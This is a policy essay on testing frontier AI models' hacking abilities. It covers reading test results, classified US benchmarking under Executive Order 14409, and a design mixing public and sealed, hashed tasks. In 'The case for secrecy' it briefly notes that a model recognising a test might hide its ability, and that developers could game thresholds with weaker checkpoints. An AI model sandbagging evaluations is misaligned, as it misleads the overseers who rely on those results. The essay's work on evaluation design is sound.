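1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on? If they were off, who could get hold of such a version, and how soon might an open-weight model match it?
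2. Where did the model start? Breaking into a network and taking it over from the inside are different achievements.
3. Which protections were on, and how old were the security fixes? "Hardened" is not an answer.
4. Was anyone trying to detect and stop the model, and would anyone do so on the system you care about?
5. Is the headline figure the best run, the median or the average? How many runs were there, and on how many different targets?
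6. What did the testers count as success, and what would an attacker still have to do to cause damage?
7. How much did each attempt cost, and was the model still improving when the budget ran out?
8. How did an older model or an ordinary security tool do under the same conditions? Without this comparison, a score can't show what the new model adds.
9. If the evidence comes from real use, what else changed at the same time? Check spending first.
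10. If the model failed, could a longer run, a better scaffold or a human partner have changed the result?
11. Is your own system easier or harder to attack than the one in the test, and how quickly could you fix a flaw if someone told you about it today?

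## Choosing between public, held-out and classified tests

Readers can ask those questions only about published scores. The US government uses a test with secret tasks and a secret threshold to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Other testers keep only their tasks secret, and some publish everything. A testing programme has to decide separately whether to publish its tasks, method, threshold, scores and the decisions based on those scores.

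| | Public test | Held-out test | Classified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the tasks | Anyone | The tester and people it chooses | People with a security clearance and a reason to look |
| What outsiders can do | Rerun the test, find faults, add models | Compare published scores, taking the tasks on trust | Read whatever officials choose to release |
| How long the tasks stay fresh | Until models train on the solutions | Until somebody leaks or copies them | The same, but leaking is a crime |
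| What tasks can safely contain | Flaws with a published fix | Some unfixed flaws | Unfixed flaws and intelligence about real attackers |
| Main danger | High scores from memory | Faults that outsiders can't find | Faults and abuses that outsiders can't find |

Tasks withheld from the public can still reach developers. If a model runs on its developer's servers, every task passes through those servers, and the developer could keep a copy the first time anyone runs the test. A tester can forbid this by contract, but preventing it requires running the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

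### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced it would restrict Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process" to assess AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

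The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model early, and can help choose those partners. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

Thirty days is plenty of time to run existing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. But a model that does something unexpected may need new tests. Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level after first being unable to rule it out.

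The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute authorising it, and the order doesn't cite one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the order. Major developers can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. IAPS welcomed the order as a step towards the institutions needed to handle AI security crises, but thought it left important questions about implementation open.

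### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The two sides then negotiated in private for 19 days, and the agreement that ended the shutdown left no clear guidance for other companies facing similar controls.

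OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said it did so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two episodes together as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

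These episodes are good evidence that the government can put heavy pressure on a developer, but weaker evidence about the framework itself, because both happened before it existed and the Fable 5 order relied on a separate legal power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But any company deciding whether to volunteer a model will still consider how the government treated Anthropic.

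### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that open-source developers were largely left out, so the biggest companies know the rules better than their smaller competitors.

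The White House's AI vetting plan would exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If the final version keeps that exemption, it will have a large gap. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. The NSA doesn't need permission to test a model once its weights are public, but by then attackers have it too. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, and an exempt developer would have no arrangement for providing one.

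In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government first responded in September with 132 pages, blacking out nearly everything of substance (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

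*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders still couldn't answer in October: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI tests American models before release, so its work depends on the answer to the last question.

### Reports that the government held models back

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The article doesn't name the rejected models, give a source for the claim or explain what "rejected" means. The claim may partly refer to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, so if they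 did block other models, they must have persuaded the developers or used some other legal power.

VandeHei reported that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

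The NSA has disputed the reports about a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on codes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). For now, a request to pause the encryption work is plausible. The claim about rejected models is a lead for reporters to follow up, and a tracking programme shouldn't count it as evidence that any model passed or failed a test.

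### The case for secrecy

There is a strong case for secrecy, although the order doesn't explain why the benchmarking has to be classified, and VandeHei found it unclear why the stricter reviews were kept quiet.

A task can keep measuring skill for years if it and its answers stay secret, which matters when one good cyber range takes five months to build. Secrecy also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A model that had seen the tasks in training might know when to hide its ability.

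Developers can also game a threshold they know. If a score of 60% triggers a month's delay, a developer has a reason to produce a model that scores 58%. It could submit a weaker checkpoint, or train the model to fail the kinds of task on the test while leaving it dangerous in other ways. A developer that doesn't know the tasks or the threshold has to make the model safer in general to be confident of passing.

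The best tests also contain material that attackers could use. A task built on an unfixed flaw reveals where the flaw is, and a transcript of a successful run shows how to exploit it. Even the scores can help attackers, since a detailed public ranking of open-weight models by skill at attacking hospital software would help criminals choose a model.

Intelligence agencies also have a reason of their own to keep tests secret. The NSA may know how a foreign spy service breaks into power companies, and a simulated attack based on those methods would be an excellent test. Publishing it would show the spy service what the NSA had discovered, and perhaps how. Similarly, with the encryption research, rival governments that learned a model had made progress on a certain kind of code would know that the approach was worth trying.

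The risk of leaking answers or attack material is a reason to hide tasks and transcripts. Protecting intelligence may also justify hiding some scores, when a test imitates a particular enemy or target. But none of these reasons justifies hiding who makes the decision, what legal power they use, how long a restriction can last or how a company can appeal. The unpublished framework, which the government doesn't classify, presumably covers these matters.

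Only the argument about gaming supports hiding the threshold, and secrecy is a poor way to prevent gaming. The order lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered. Suppose a company has 15 checkpoints of steadily increasing ability. It asks about the eighth, then about the fourth if the answer is yes or the twelfth if it is no. After four such answers, it knows which checkpoint, if any, first crosses the threshold. The NSA could refuse to answer so many questions, but the company would still learn something from each answer it got, while a hospital or a rival company would learn nothing.

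Publishing the threshold would also do less harm if the government, rather than the developer, ran the test on tasks the developer had never seen. The developer couldn't aim for 58% by picking a bad scaffold or a small token budget, because it wouldn't control either. It could still make the model weaker at hacking in general, but that would actually reduce risk.

### The case for public tests

Public tests let outsiders find mistakes. Repairs to CVE-Bench's graders lowered some success rates by up to 32.5%, and anyone could check both the faults and the repairs. A classified test can have the same faults, but far fewer people can notice them. If its grader accepted a crashed server as a successful attack, a harmless model would look dangerous, and the developer would have no way to find out why.

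Defenders of secrecy can point out that careful insiders find many faults too, as CVE-Bench's own builders did, and that the NSA has plenty of skilled staff. But the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so the staff looking for errors work for the director whose decision they might overturn. Outside checking also raises disputes over judgement, such as whether a test suits the models it ranks. This happened with CAISI's nonpublic tests of DeepSeek.

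Public tests also make comparison easier, because developers, foreign governments and universities can all run the same test. The European Commission can't enforce its own rules with an American score that it isn't allowed to see. Sharing classified tests with close allies partly solves this problem, but it still excludes most countries and nearly all researchers. Restricted access also makes it hard to combine results into a trend, which requires testing many models in the same way over several years.

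Accountability is the most important consideration for a government test. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified, but wants the criteria for restricting a model to be public because companies can't plan around a standard they can't see. It also wants the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Under its proposal, emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing them.

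The Center for American Progress describes how secrecy could hide abuse. Officials could give one political party early access as a trusted partner and refuse it to the other. The president could also block the release of one company's model but allow a release by a competitor in which he or his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for honest mistakes.

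Secret oversight is only a partial answer. Judges and members of the congressional intelligence committees can read classified results, but they can act only if somebody tells them that a model was held back. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer not to complain. The government could disclose that it restricted a model, when, and on what legal basis, without revealing any test tasks.

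Finally, most defenders have no security clearance, so they can't use classified results. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with AI-enabled defence. If an engineer at a water company knows from a public test that new models can get from one infected laptop to the control systems in a day, they can use that result to argue for separating the office network from the control network.

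The NSA can respond by issuing unclassified warnings, as it did about encryption at the start of December, with guidance for companies on upgrading. In VandeHei's account, the public got a warning that didn't explain how to carry out an attack, but it came months after the companies had first raised the issue. Replacing encryption across a large organisation takes a long time, so some defenders could have used those months.

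### A proposal for independent assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposes adding an outside check without making the tests public. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do long-term research for a government agency but are formally separate from it. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The US government has a similar arrangement for cloud services, in which outside assessors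 examine a service's security and an agency then decides whether to authorise it.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. The order has no such criteria, so a water company that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it failed to qualify or was never considered.

Using research centres solves some practical problems. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, which keeps the added cost manageable. Agreements with their sponsors restrict their outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* likewise values these centres for combining a long partnership with an agency and enough independence to give objective advice.

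The assessors are much less independent of the government than of the companies. The proposal counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking as an advantage, but a centre that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is broken. Independent assessors would therefore be good at finding technical faults but less effective at protecting against political misuse. Publishing how often an agency overruled its assessor would help, without revealing anything about the tasks.

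Using an assessor also takes time. If the assessor used ten of the 30 days, the NSA would lose a third of its testing period. It would be better for the assessor to check the benchmark before any model arrives and then review a sample of transcripts from each test.

### NIST's platform for unreleased data

NIST has built a held-out testing system for other kinds of AI. According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (24 July 2026), some organisations contribute original data and a task that nobody else can see, and others submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, task, score and uncertainty.

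Under this arrangement, a data provider learns how well leading models do its own work without having to run a test, and a developer gets a comparison with its rivals on data that none of them could have trained on. Because the model is sent to the data, the tasks never reach the developer's servers.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* doesn't yet test hacking. Its question-and-answer page lists the first subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases. For now, NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data.

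A cyber version would need more security. NIST treats the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret. That may be enough for puzzles and flaws that are already being fixed, but not for an unfixed flaw in a phone used by millions. The leading developers would also have to hand over their most valuable models, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Open-weight models would be an easy place to start because their developers have already made the weights public.

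### A mixed design

A programme can get most of the benefits of both public and secret tests by combining them. For example, it could write 200 tasks by the same rules, publish 100 of them chosen at random and keep the rest secret.

| Part | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 100 public anchor tasks | Whether other teams get the same scores, and how new models compare with old ones | Skill on tasks the model hasn't seen |
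| 100 sealed tasks, with published hashes | Skill on unseen tasks, and that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results | That the tasks are sound, or that no copy has leaked |
| Published methods and total scores | Whether the test suits a decision, and how fast scores are rising | That the tester followed its own method |
| Retired tasks | Faults in old tasks, and errors in old scores for models that people can still run | Whether today's sealed tasks have new faults |

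Choosing the public half at random makes the two halves about equally hard, so a higher score on the public half is a sign of leaked answers. If a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks and 60 of 100 sealed ones, with one attempt at each, the gap is 20 percentage points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For a model that solves about 70% of the tasks, the true gap would have to be about 18 points for the comparison to detect it four times out of five. The comparison wouldn't detect training on the test's format, since that would raise both scores.

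#### Sealing the tasks

As Anthropic did with its findings on Mythos Preview, the tester publishes a hash of each secret file. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put each task in a file with its environment, grader and a known solution.
2. Add a long random number to the file.
3. Publish the 100 hashes before testing any model, in several places the tester doesn't control.
4. Test the models and publish the scores.
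5. When a task retires, release its file so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it.

The random number stops people from guessing the contents, which matters mainly for short files. If a government published the hash of a whole-number threshold between 0% and 100%, anyone could compute all 101 possible hashes and see which one matched. Hashing the threshold together with a long random number creates too many possibilities to check.

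Matching hashes prove that the file existed when the tester published the hash and hasn't changed since, but not that the tester used it. A dishonest tester could seal 300 tasks and report only the 100 that gave the score it wanted, so testers should promise beforehand to count every sealed task and explain any exclusions.

A hash also doesn't show that a task works. To check that, an outside auditor could pick 20 of the 100 sealed tasks at random after the hashes are public and examine them under a confidentiality agreement. If 10 of the 100 were broken, the auditor would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The research centres in Liu's proposal could audit tasks that require a clearance.

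The NSA could use the same method for its own test by publishing a hash of its threshold and scoring rules before it received a model. The hash wouldn't reveal anything secret to the public. If a company later challenged a decision, a judge or a congressional committee could open the file in private and confirm that officials hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the result.

#### Publishing the method and the scores

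The tester can fill in the disclosure template almost as fully for the sealed tasks as for public ones. It can describe the tasks by type, such as "30 flaws in web applications, all discovered after January 2026", without identifying any of them.

Scores should be totals for fairly large groups of tasks, because a total for only two would reveal almost exactly which tasks a model had solved. The tester also has to limit how often a developer can submit a model, because a developer with many submissions can keep whichever one happened to score well. If a developer submits ten equally good versions that each solve 60% of tasks on average, and luck affects each one separately, the best of the ten will score about 67%.

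The published record of a government test should include its decisions: the model, the date, whether the model crossed the threshold and what the agency then asked for. If a date or name would reveal intelligence, the agency can publish a yearly count of decisions instead.

#### Retiring tasks

Every quarter, the tester picks 25 of the sealed tasks at random, retires them and replaces them with new ones. A task therefore stays sealed for a year on average, and the 75 tasks that carry over each quarter are enough to link one quarter's scores to the next. Random selection also keeps the retired tasks similar to the sealed ones, so a gap between later models' scores on the two sets is again a sign of leaked answers.

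The tester releases a retired task about six months after a fix becomes available for the vulnerability it uses. Other researchers can then check the task for faults and rerun an open-weight model to verify its reported score. If they find that 5 of 25 released tasks were broken, the unreleased tasks probably have a similar problem, because the same people wrote them by the same rules. Knowing that every task will become public also gives the tester a good reason to write them carefully.

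Some tasks may never be safe to release, for example because they rely on classified intelligence or on a flaw in equipment that its owners can't update. The tester should report how many files remain sealed past their release date. If that number keeps growing, outsiders are losing the ability to check the tester's work.

#### Who would pay, and what it would need

The main cost is writing tasks. If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year and needs two weeks to write and check a task, each task would cost about $8,000. The first 200 tasks would then cost $1.6 million, and 100 replacements a year would cost $800,000. At about $10 a run, the average for AISI's longer runs, running a model five times on all 200 tasks would cost $10,000, so testing 20 models a year would cost $200,000. Audits, secure computers, management and simulated networks would be extra. A simulated network would cost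 about $420,000 if five people at the same salary spent five months building it.

AI developers could easily afford this, but a tester shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests. A public body could collect the same fee from every large developer, whatever its scores, and hire the tester itself. Government funding avoids that conflict but is less certain. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and Executive Order 14409 relies on money that agencies already have. Executive orders are also easy to cancel. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it. A programme funded by two governments would be harder to shut down, and other countries would more readily accept its results.

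The programme would need more than money to keep running. The tester would need a legal right or a long contract for access to new models, since a developer that expects a bad result could otherwise withdraw. It would also need a way to run closed models without showing the sealed tasks to their developers, or at least an enforceable ban on developers keeping copies. The tester should leave encrypted copies of the sealed files with two other institutions, so that others could still check the published hashes against the tasks if the programme closed.
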